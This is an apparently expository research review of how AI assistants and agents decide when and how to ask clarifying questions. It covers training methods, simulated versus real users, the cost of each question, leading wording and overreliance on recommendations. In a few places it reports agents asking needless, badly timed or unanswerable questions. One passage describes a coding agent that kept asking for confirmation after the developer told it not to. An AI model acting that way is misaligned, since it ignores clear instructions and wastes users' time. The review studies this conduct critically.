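| Named the right object | 78.2% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 99.2% |
| Right object and ideal number of questions, when two were needed | 1.6% | 85.9% | 66.0% | 62.3% | 85.3% |
| The same, when three or more were needed | 2.1% | 47.9% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 56.2% |
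| Average points | 0.486 | 0.938 | 0.926 | 0.918 | 0.940 |

The results in the first two rows are less impressive than they look. When a request was clear, the list contained only one object, so a model could decide whether to ask by counting the objects. Training on 150 cases was nearly enough to teach a model this. In a real shop, the model would first have to work out which objects the customer might mean.

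Knowing when to stop asking questions was harder. In one case with eight possible objects, a question about brand narrowed them to five, and a question about position narrowed them to two. GRPO and ArCHer then guessed wrong, while the supervised model and BACE asked a third question. In cases that needed several questions, the most common error of GRPO and ArCHer was stopping one question too early. Results also varied between training runs, and in one of its five runs GRPO almost stopped asking second questions.

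Over 99% of BACE's decisions follow a rule that a programmer could write by hand, which is to keep asking as long as more than one object remains. The rule works because each question takes only 0.1 points off the score. With two objects left, guessing earns 0 points on average, while asking a question that identifies the object and then answering earns 0.9. Guessing would be better only if a question took off more than 1 point, which is as much as a right answer earns. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can keep track of what is still unknown, but hardly tests whether it can weigh a question against the user's time.

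Reinforcement learning may be more useful for tasks where the best move can't be calculated. Supervised training needs the right move at every step, which the researchers could calculate only because they had the full list of objects and knew which one was correct. Reinforcement learning needs only the result of each conversation, though all three versions trained this way started from the supervised model.

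### Simulated users and real ones

None of these six projects tested its trained model with real users. A language model or a script always simulated the user, usually with a written profile or goal to answer from. A simulated user doesn't get bored, and its preferences are fixed before the first question. Real people are less consistent, like the GATE participant who broke their own rule about email addresses. A model trained on profiles may learn to ask questions that only someone with a written profile could answer.

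Even changing the simulated user can reduce the gains. STaR-GATE's win rate was 72% when Mixtral played the user, but 65% with a smaller Mistral model and at most 62% with Gemma. These two models may be worse at playing the part, but real users won't behave like Mixtral either, so the gains may be smaller with them too.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, using the same AI agent. The simulated users varied less than the people did and were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong, which can change how often the agent succeeds. Many also rated the agent more favourably than people did. A model trained with such users gets little practice at finding out what a person has left unsaid, or at recovering from a question that annoyed them.

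In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether these differences matter for training. They trained copies of a small Qwen assistant with different simulated users, keeping everything else the same, and had 283 people compare the results. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person, which is the most common approach. The other was trained on messages people had sent to chatbots.

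| Comparison | How often people preferred the first assistant |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing model, against untrained | 50.6% |
| Trained with the model of real messages, against untrained | 58.1% |
| Trained with the model of real messages, against trained with the role-playing model | 57.3% |

Training with the role-playing model improved the assistant's score with that simulated user but made no detectable difference with people. STaR-GATE and similar methods rely on the same kind of role-play, so their gains may not carry over to people either. Suh and colleagues didn't test this directly, because they rewarded the quality of whole conversations rather than clarifying questions. Training with realistic users helped most in open-ended work such as creative writing and had no significant benefit in mathematics and coding. Clarifying questions matter most in open-ended work,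 so training models to ask them may depend heavily on a realistic user.

Making the role-play more varied helped only partly. On an automatic test based on real requests, an assistant trained with varied personas, including an impatient one, beat the untrained assistant 61.3% of the time. Training with the model of real messages raised this to 68.4%, and with a larger version of that model to 75.0%. A larger role-playing model brought no clear improvement.

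The assistants trained with role-playing models also did much worse when tested with the simulated user based on real messages. Suh and colleagues therefore suggest testing a trained model with unfamiliar simulated users before trying it on people. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a test of this kind. Its simulated user was trained on human conversations and on 13 realistic habits. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user, across all nine simulated users that neither group had been trained with.

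## What questions cost the user

Every question takes some of the user's time and attention. To decide whether to ask, a system has to weigh that against the harm an answer would prevent.

### Five costs and how to measure them

Time is the easiest burden to measure. It includes the time users spend reading the question, thinking, answering and waiting for the next question, though the GATE experiment left out the waiting.

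Researchers usually measure mental effort by asking people to rate it, as the GATE and robot studies did. Some also count words, but a short question can require a lot of thought.

When a question interrupts something else the user is doing, they also need time to get back to it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from the 2000s on how the timing of an interruption affects people's work and how long they take to recover. If the user is away, the question delays the system instead.

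Answers can also disclose personal information. Asking which foods to leave out of a meal plan reveals less about the user's health or religion than asking why. Researchers could measure this burden by counting the sensitive details needed to answer each question, or by recording how often people decline to answer.

Finally, the user may give up. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) tested a product search system that asked questions. People answered 11 to 21 questions on average, and most continued until they reached the product they wanted. Some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. Giving up is harder to detect in ordinary web search. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) points out that clicks are an incomplete measure of satisfaction, because several parts of a results page can give people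 what they need.

The number of questions is a poor substitute for these measures. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), AI agents that operate a computer asked simulated users 609 questions. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Two questions about the same thing can also take different amounts of work to answer. *iPrefBench* (2026) found that phone agents sometimes asked the user to choose a colour or a seating section without listing the options on the screen, so the user had to look them up.

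### When a question is worth its cost

A system should ask when the answer would prevent more expected loss than the question causes. Suppose a mistake loses the user 10 points and a question loses 2. If the system's best guess is right 60% of the time, acting on it has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. A fully informative answer would prevent that loss, so the system should ask. If the guess is right 90% of the time, the answer would prevent a loss of only 1 point, so the system should go ahead without asking. The two losses are equal when the guess is right 80% of the time.

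Real answers are less reliable. In the 2020 product search, 12% to 17% of people's answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for. The next table assumes two options and a system that makes the best use of the answer.

| Best guess is right | User's answer is right | Expected loss without asking | Expected loss after asking | Loss avoided | Worth 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
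| 60% | 100% | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | Yes |
| 60% | 85% | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 60% | 75% | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| 90% | 100% | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | No |
| 90% | 85% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | No |

In the last row, the question is useless even if answering it takes the user no effort. If the user contradicts the system's guess, the guess still has a 61% chance of being right, so the system should keep it whatever the user says.

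Users can also answer a question sincerely without helping the agent. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. Listing the available years would probably have helped.

*CONTRA* (2026) applies part of this rule to programming. It keeps only questions whose answers would change what the program does, and asks at most five. With all four models tested, it was better than three other methods at asking the necessary questions while avoiding unnecessary ones.

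### A study of people who could stop at any time

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant to make good use of a few questions. They define the value of a question as follows:

value = expected quality of the best result after the answer − expected quality of the best result now

A question can have a high information gain and still be worth little by this measure. Suppose someone making a furniture catalogue wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant may be equally unsure about what food to show and what wood the table should be made of, but the question about the table is worth more.

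Each training case began with a person's detailed description of a photograph. A language model split the description into at least 20 facts. A program hid between 1 and 15 of them, and a model wrote a short request containing the rest. The assistant, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, saw only the request. It questioned a simulated user who had the full description, then wrote its own description of the photograph. Its reward was the share of hidden facts that its description contained.

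The researchers trained one version with a patient user, who answered one question for each hidden fact. They trained another with an impatient user, who could stop earlier:

P(user stops after b answers or fewer) = (b / B)^1.5

B is the number of questions allowed. If B is 10, the user has a 35% chance of stopping by the fifth answer and gives 6.5 answers on average. The assistant isn't told when the user will stop, so it ought to learn to ask the most valuable questions first.

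The table shows the share of hidden facts that each version recovered in 78 new cases.

| Assistant | No questions | Patient user | Impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% | about 28% |
| Trained with patient users | 13.6% | 78.2% | 69.1% |
| Trained with impatient users | 18.2% | 76.4% | 65.9% |

Training greatly improved the questions, but practising with impatient users gave no clear advantage, even when the test user was impatient. When the trained assistants could decide when to stop asking, they tended to stop too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less on average.

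Pranav M R and colleagues then compared the version trained with patient users with the untrained model in a preregistered study of 76 people. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph and wrote a prompt to recreate it. The assistant asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop whenever they liked. An image generator then produced a single picture from the assistant's description. Each participant did three rounds with each assistant, for a total of 456. The researchers offered a bonus for close matches.

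| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 s | 440 s |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the final picture with one generated from the participant's first prompt, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The trained assistant's advantage was statistically significant, although both gains were small. The advantage was clearest when people answered three to five questions and was not significant when they answered none or one. This suggests that the improvement came from the questions rather than better guessing.

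People answered 43% fewer questions with the trained assistant, and the conversations took 18% less time but contained 37% more words. Counting only the questions would overstate the saving. The reward probably encouraged longer exchanges, because it limited the number of questions but not their length. The trained assistant often asked broad questions, such as what to include in the background. In a check of the simulated user's answers, 31% revealed at least two hidden facts.

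Research on search engines seems to suggest the opposite. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) found that specific questions were more effective than generic ones, that short, ambiguous queries benefited most from clarification, and that poorly worded questions could frustrate and confuse people. The results may differ because someone looking at a photograph can easily list everything in the background, while a person searching for something unfamiliar may not know what to add.

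It is unclear why participants stopped earlier with the trained assistant. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough, but the longer questions may also have discouraged some of them. The study didn't measure mental effort or ask people how satisfied they were with the pictures. Participants also had the answer in front of them throughout, unlike someone still working out what they want. This may be why training with simulated users carried over to people here, whereas the role-playing users that Suh and colleagues tested brought no detectable benefit.

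### Coding agents with incomplete requests

These costs are convenient to study in programming because automatic tests can show whether the finished software works. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent could ask a simulated client any number of questions, but only before it started programming. The table shows how many tasks passed every test.

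| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The requests left out so much that asking questions would be worth almost any reasonable burden on the user. Still, the answers closed only about half to three-fifths of the gap to full requirements. The best of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

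Asking more questions doesn't always help. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from real reports of software problems and had several models question a simulated user. The same coding agent then tried to fix each problem.

| Who asked the questions | Average questions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
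| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Small model trained for the task | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, with the full report supplied | 0 | 41.6% |

The trained model solved only three more of the 250 problems than GPT-5, so its main advantage is that it needed 41% fewer questions. Training rewarded the model for asking questions that users could answer and that sought the most useful information. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than when the model asked no questions.

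Some of GPT-5's questions would also have required a lot of work from a real user. In one case, it asked for a small test project and the file generated from it, and asked whether unwanted spaces came from the text or from the typesetting program's internal spacing. The trained model asked for a screenshot, an example and the software versions. In another case, all of GPT-5's questions were unanswerable, and the trained model asked nothing.

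Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that details of the error were most closely associated with success, ahead of a description of the correct behaviour. *RealSWE* (2026) instead recommends that agents ask about the desired behaviour when fixing a bug and about the reason for the request when adding a feature. The first study's ranking is uncertain because its margins of error overlap, so the two studies don't establish which question agents should ask first.

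### The cost of asking late

An answer is also worth less the more work the agent has already done on a wrong assumption. Gulati and colleagues describe an agent that spends 30 steps building a quarterly report before it discovers that the user meant fiscal quarters. To measure this effect, they removed information from tasks and supplied it at different points in the work. The table shows the share of short tasks involving online tools that agents solved in at least one of three attempts.

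| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% of the work | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Which data to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

An answer about the goal lost about three quarters of its value if it came 30% of the way through the task instead of 10%. An answer about the data was less useful even early on, and after 90% of the work it did more harm than good. These averages come from a small number of tasks, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

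In a separate test on simulated office work, the agents could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through, which is late for a question about the goal.

### How often deployed agents ask

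Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in logs of real use, its coding agent Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

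Anthropic also found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse in a public collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions. Claude Code stopped to ask in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users objected to about half of its turns when corrections and complaints made after it had finished are included. The developers had chosen to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical, and the two studies may have counted questions differently.

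Questions probably could not have prevented most of these objections. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 16,118 cases where a developer objected to something an agent had done, some of them from an earlier release of the same collection. Incomplete or ambiguous instructions contributed to 15% of the cases. In one, a developer asked for pagination and got endless scrolling instead of numbered pages. Failure to follow a clear instruction contributed to 36%, including cases where an agent kept asking for confirmation after the developer told it not to.

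In 90.5% of cases, the developer lost only effort and trust because of the mistake, and just 11 cases involved damage that was hard to reverse. A coding agent can often go ahead with its best guess on a small edit that the developer can easily undo. The possible loss from deleting data or publishing a release is large enough to justify a question first, even when the agent is fairly sure.

### Assumptions, drafts and batches

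Instead of asking a question or guessing silently, the agent can go ahead and tell the user what it has assumed. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot with one tool for asking the user a question and waiting for the answer, and another for notifying the user while it carries on.

To compare the options, suppose again that a question costs 2 points and an uncorrected mistake costs 10. Reading a notice costs 0.2, and correcting a wrong assumption costs 5. If the user always notices a wrong assumption, the expected costs are as follows:

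| | Best guess is right 60% of the time | Best guess is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Ask first | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| State the assumption | 2.2 | 0.7 |

Stating the assumption burdens the user least when the guess is usually right and the user can correct it in time. This advantage depends on users reading the stated assumption. If they miss half of the wrong assumptions, the value in the bottom right cell rises to 0.95, almost the same as for guessing silently. The model should ask before taking an action that nobody can undo.

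A draft is better than a question when the system can produce it quickly and the user can easily spot what is wrong with it. A picture meets both conditions, but a large program may take longer to check than several questions would take to answer. In the SWE-chat sessions, only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the developers' saved work, though developers may have learned something from the rest. Drafts also work best when the request already contains the essentials. Pranav M R and colleagues cite a method that improves pictures by having users choose between them. Its creators say it has difficulty recovering a main object that the first prompt left out.

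Asking several questions at once interrupts the user less often. Suppose each interruption takes 1 point of effort and each answer takes 1. Three separate questions then take 6 points, and a batch of three takes 4. But if the first answer makes the other two questions unnecessary, asking one at a time takes only 2. Batching therefore takes less effort on average if the chance that the first answer will be enough is below 50%. It also suits clients who will be hard to reach later. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange.

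The robot with the two tools also saves settled answers as standing preferences. The user then has to answer a question only once for many tasks, as long as their preference stays the same.

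## How questions change answers and later judgement

Questions take up the user's time, and they can also change what the user says and does. A question can suggest its own answer. It can make a feature seem more important than it did before the system named it. It can also lead the user to trust whatever comes next, including mistakes. The coffee robot could have any of these effects by asking about the laptop:

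| Possible effect | More neutral wording | More leading wording |
|---|---|---|
| The question suggests an answer | "Does it matter to you how close the cup gets to the laptop, or not?" | "You want me to keep the cup away from the laptop, don't you?" |
| The laptop seems more important | "How much does distance from the laptop matter, compared with keeping the cup level?" | "Coffee can destroy a laptop. How much does distance from the laptop matter?" |
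| The user checks less afterwards | "Does distance from the laptop matter? I may still get other things wrong." | "Does distance from the laptop matter? Once I know, I'll get this exactly right." |

Suggestion and added importance distort what the robot learns about the user. Misplaced trust can do harm even when the robot has learned the right thing, because the user may miss a mistake they would otherwise have caught.

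### Leading questions and agreement

Much of the classic evidence on leading questions concerns memory. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. People gave higher estimates when the question used "smashed" than when it used "collided", "bumped", "contacted" or "hit". A week later, the "smashed" group was also more likely to report broken glass, although the film showed none. According to a Pacific University summary, 32% of the "smashed" group reported broken glass, compared with 14% of the "hit" group.

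A question can also contain a false assumption. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Three groups then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One was about a security camera where the robbers dropped off the car, although they had arrived on foot. The table shows how many of the five false details people remembered as true.

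| How people answered the misleading questions | Immediately | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that also confirmed their answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot and the survey did not differ significantly in how many false memories they produced, but the chatbot that immediately confirmed answers produced significantly more than either. The researchers wrote the misleading questions and instructed the language model to reinforce the answers, so we can't tell how often an ordinary assistant would mislead people.

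The coffee robot would similarly assume that distance matters to the user if it asked, "How far from the laptop should I keep the cup?" A user who doesn't care may still name a distance. Researchers can check a memory against the video, but they have no such record of a preference, so a leading question's effect on preferences is harder to detect.

Another weakness of yes-or-no questions is that some people tend to say yes whatever the question, which survey researchers call acquiescence or agreement bias. Suppose half of all users care about the laptop and always say so, and one in five of the others says yes to be agreeable. A yes then raises the probability that the user cares from 50% to 83%, while a no lowers it to zero. A system that treats a yes as being as reliable as a no will conclude that too many features matter.

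*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for this bias by asking language models whether a contract clause is "valid" or "void", and then asking only whether it is valid. If the models answer "yes" to the second question more often than they answer "valid" to the first, agreement bias could be the reason. A developer could run the same comparison with users.

A suggested value can influence people too. In two laboratory experiments from *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, the rating a recommender system displayed for a television programme influenced how viewers rated it just after watching. A robot that asks whether 30 centimetres from the laptop is enough may similarly get an answer close to 30.

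### Wording in reward learning

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of question wording in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Participants first learned the scoring rules of a delivery game, in which each move loses a point, each coin earns one and reaching the destination earns 50. They then compared short sections of possible routes. One section might collect more points, while the other heads more sensibly towards the destination.

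One group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", another which path had "better immediate outcomes", and a third which reflected "better decision-making". Asking about outcomes produced a small but significant shift towards the path with more points so far, while asking about decision-making produced no significant shift. Each group had only nine people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

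In a second version, the map had tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. The researchers kept the question about decisions and replaced the one about outcomes. Neither question had a significant effect in the intended direction. The replacement, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", instead moved people significantly towards judging the quality of the decisions. It seems hard to predict the effect of a wording without testing it.

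Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this influence as useful. A robot has to assume a rule for how people compare paths, and it learns better if people follow it. All the participants had learned the same scoring, so the wording changed how they applied a goal they already had. The experiment can't show whether a question would change the goal itself.

### Finding a preference or creating one

Suppose the robot asks whether the distance between the coffee and the laptop matters, and a user who has never thought about it says yes. The question may have reminded them of something they already cared about, or they may have formed the preference while answering.

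The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic are closely associated with the second view. According to the description of their book *The Construction of Preference*, people sometimes construct preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available. Slovic's 1995 article of the same name describes some of the evidence, including an experiment in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose between two bets and later named the lowest price they would accept for each.

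| | Chance of winning | Winnings | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Riskier bet | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 5 chips | +9 chips |

People chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had been reporting a fixed preference, choosing and pricing should have ranked the bets in the same order.

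Slovic explains this partly by people giving more weight to the features that match the question. They pay more attention to the amounts of money when naming a price and to the chances of winning when choosing. In a later study that used prizes such as a dinner for two instead of money, such reversals fell from 41% to 24%. If the same thing happens in shopping, an assistant may conclude that price matters more to a customer if it asks for a maximum price than if it shows two products to choose between.

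On the opposing view, people already have values and report them with varying accuracy. Most people don't want to ruin their laptop, even if no one has mentioned it, and a question may only connect this concern to the coffee. Slovic also reports that economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People may have found their real preferences with practice, although the penalties may simply have taught them to be consistent.

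Both views probably describe part of what happens. Users likely want to protect the laptop before they are asked about it. But few have considered how many centimetres closer to a person the cup may pass to protect it, so they may have to work that out when asked. This is another reason to trust a user's yes more than an exact weight. Simon and colleagues (2008) add that people change their preferences while they are deciding, so the order of a conversation could affect the result.

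A 2003 shopping experiment by Häubl and Murray, listed in the references of *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, suggests that a preference can last without having been there all along. When a digital shopping assistant took a product attribute into account, that attribute became more prominent in people's purchases, and the effect could persist when they later chose without the assistant. Users mentioning a feature unprompted, or giving the same answer to differently worded questions, would be better evidence that a preference already existed.

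### What GATE's check could have missed

Li and colleagues found no sign that their interviews had shifted people's preferences. For each test case, the share of interviewed participants who said yes was generally close to the share of prompt writers who did. This is reassuring about a large shift in one direction, but individual changes can cancel out, as in this invented example:

| 100 people judging one article | Before the interview | After the interview |
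|---|---|---|
| Would read it | 50 | 50 |
| Would not read it | 50 | 50 |
| Changed from yes to no | – | 15 |
| Changed from no to yes | – | 15 |

The overall figures are identical even though 30 people changed their minds. To detect these changes, researchers would have to ask the same people before and after the interview. They would also need a second group that answered twice without an interview, because some people change their answers anyway.

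The groups were also small. For articles, the check compared 92 interviewed people with 30 prompt writers. If half of each group would normally say yes to an article, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 20 percentage points, so a real shift of 10 points on a single article could go unnoticed.

The prompt writers had also spent up to five minutes thinking about their preferences. If both tasks changed people's judgements in the same way, comparing the two groups wouldn't reveal the change. Interviewed participants could look back at their conversation while judging the test cases. The researchers told them to follow their intuition if it conflicted with what they had said, but couldn't verify that they did. Someone might have stuck to an answer that a question had suggested.

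The study also did not compare leading and neutral versions of the same question. Mixtral's long conversation about post-apocalyptic fiction shows how a leading question might affect later judgement. Mixtral asked whether the user had looked into how such fiction might inspire emergency shelters or food storage. The user hadn't, but said it sounded interesting. A model reading this answer could count emergency planning as one of the user's interests, although Mixtral had introduced the subject.

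### Less checking after a question

Li and colleagues also warned that interactive questioning might lead users to rely too much on a model's predictions. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a similar risk in *Is That Clear?*, an experiment in which 180 people each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip.

Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a preference that the request left open. The smart lock, for example, had to be installed within a week, but the request left open whether the user would fit it themselves. Half the participants received a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions, each about a different part of the decision, and their recommendation followed their answers.

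Every participant saw one correct recommendation and two that each broke a single requirement. In the lock example, the faulty version met the user's wish to fit the lock themselves but included a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. The researchers had prepared the paragraphs in advance, so both groups saw the same faults. They also told participants to check each recommendation against the requirements.

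| | No questions | Two questions | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 s | 55 s | Yes |
| Time spent evaluating it afterwards | 81 s | 60 s | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged, correct ones | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty ones | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Accepted the faulty paragraph itself | 57% | 66% | No |
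| Described the fault when requesting changes | 38% | 30% | No |
| Later reported noticing the fault | 50% | 40% | No |
| Opened any of the sources | 46% | 37% | No |

People who had answered questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check. They also made fewer requests for changes based on personal preference (11% against 19%), so the questions worked as intended. There was no significant difference in general trust in the assistant, the perceived usefulness of the recommendations or the mental effort of evaluating them, but the study was too small to rule out modest effects on these measures.

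The shorter review times don't include the time people spent answering the questions. People who answered questions also reviewed correct recommendations faster than the other group (53 seconds against 76), so the difference wasn't only because the other group spent longer examining faults.

The questions don't seem to have made people worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Without questions, people accepted correct recommendations 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones, and with questions, 24 points more often. But the questions made people more willing to accept both kinds. Whether this is harmful depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes. If these acceptance rates held for an assistant that is wrong one time in ten, users would accept about 14 more correct recommendations and one more faulty one out of every 100. In the experiment, where two out of three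 recommendations were faulty, the increase was about five correct and nine faulty per 100.

Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation with a fault in the part the questions had covered, compared with 43% when the fault was in the other part. The second figure is close to the 39% in the group without questions. People also described the fault less often when the questions had covered that part (23% against 37%), but the share who later reported noticing it did not differ significantly (37% against 43%).

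Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations that their design can't separate. Answering a question about one part of a decision may make that part feel settled. Or people may have accepted a paragraph because it suited them, since the paragraphs on the parts they were asked about followed their own choices, while the assistant picked a preference at random for the remaining part. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some people recommendations based on a profile without asking them anything, and asking others questions but ignoring their answers. People may also have read faster because they had already thought about two of the three parts.

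Participants still accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the fault, and in 90% of the cases where they had only suspected one. The decisions were imaginary, and people might check more carefully with their own money at stake. But the study used broken requirements, which are relatively easy to notice. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement and only one found a factual error.

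### Neutral wording and its limits

The simplest way to make a question less suggestive is to present both answers evenly. Zheng and colleagues did this by giving every option a benefit and a drawback. For the lock, users could either fit it themselves and deal with a sticking door, or pay for someone to visit. People still accepted more faulty recommendations after these questions, so balanced wording doesn't prevent misplaced trust. The study didn't test an unbalanced version, so it doesn't show how much the balance reduced suggestion.

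Developers can also instruct a model to ask neutrally. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) describes a German-language interviewer whose prompt includes a bad and a good example of a question. The bad one asks what the person thinks of an immigration law "which is of course important for our economy", and the good one leaves that clause out. The prompt also forbids praise, such as calling an answer an important thought, and recommends a plain acknowledgement instead. That seems sensible given how confirmation affected false memories in the robbery experiment, although the two situations are quite different.

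Researchers have begun to look for leading questions written by language models. In *SparkMe* (2026), an automated judge rated the questions that two AI interviewers had asked real people, checking whether each question introduced new content, contained assumptions or implied approval of an answer. Both interviewers scored well on average, with only two questions from one and three from the other in the worst category. But the judge was also a language model, and it rated the wording without measuring whether the questions had changed anyone's answers.

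By this standard, a feature question can never be completely neutral, because asking about the laptop brings it up however evenly the robot words the question. None of these studies ran the stricter test of randomly giving people neutral or leading versions of the same model-written question and comparing their later choices.

Having a model revise its own questions may not improve them. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), a language model wrote survey statements and then tested and revised them. Experts rated the revised statements as more biased and less clear than the originals. Survey statements differ from clarifying questions, but the result gives developers a reason to check that an automatic revision is an improvement.

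### Order and open questions

Position can influence a choice too, as it did with the identical stockings. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that people tend to favour the first and last items in a list. If a robot always puts the safer path first, it may overestimate how cautious users are. Varying the order cancels this error on average over many users but doesn't correct a single user's answer. For an important choice, the robot could ask again with the options reversed and rely on the answer only if it stays the same. This would require an extra question, and a user who remembers the first answer might repeat it to be consistent.

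The system can avoid making a feature seem more important by asking an open question before it names any. The coffee robot could start with "What should I be careful about when I bring the coffee?" If the user mentions the laptop, that is good evidence that the concern came from them. If they don't, they may still care about it, so the robot can ask. It should then record that it raised the subject and treat a yes with more caution.

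Montazeralghaem and colleagues trained models to follow a similar order, moving from general questions to specific ones. They tested this order only as a way to gather information, so its effect on suggestion is unknown.

### Helping users check the result

Once the user has answered, the system could restate the requirements and ask the user to compare them with its recommendation. Zheng and colleagues propose such a question, along with labels showing which requirements the assistant has checked, but they did not test either. In their experiment, the requirements were already on the screen beside the recommendation, so repeating them may achieve little. It would probably help more to put each requirement next to the relevant detail, such as "installation within one week" beside "bracket arrives in two weeks".

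Evidence from other settings gives some reason for caution. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which making people think before accepting advice reduced overreliance but required more effort. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with AI advice. The researchers tried a constant warning about relying on the advice, highlighting uncertain words, and giving advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions but generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. People who accept faulty advice less often may be accepting all advice less often.

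The assistant could do some of the checking itself. Zheng and colleagues suggest extra automatic checks on the parts of a recommendation that the assistant's questions covered, where users are least likely to catch a fault. For the smart lock, a program could compare the bracket's delivery date with the installation deadline before the user sees the recommendation. Such checks would take none of the user's time, but they only work for requirements the system has recorded correctly.

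## Features the system has not thought of

Like automatic checks, questions can cover only the features the system already records. A robot that measures four features can choose and word its questions well and still never ask about a fifth, even if the user cares about that one most.

### Why answers can't reveal a missing feature

Suppose a child is asleep in a bedroom beside the table, and the user mainly wants the coffee robot to be quiet near the bedroom door. The robot measures the cup's tilt, its height, and its distances from the laptop and the person, but it has no feature for noise.

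Bayes' rule gets the new probability of each account of the user by multiplying the old one:

P(account | answer) = P(account) × P(answer | account) / P(answer)

An account outside the hypothesis space has a probability of zero, and multiplying it by the likelihood of each new answer leaves it at zero. If none of the robot's hypotheses include noise, the robot can't learn that noise matters, however many questions the user answers.

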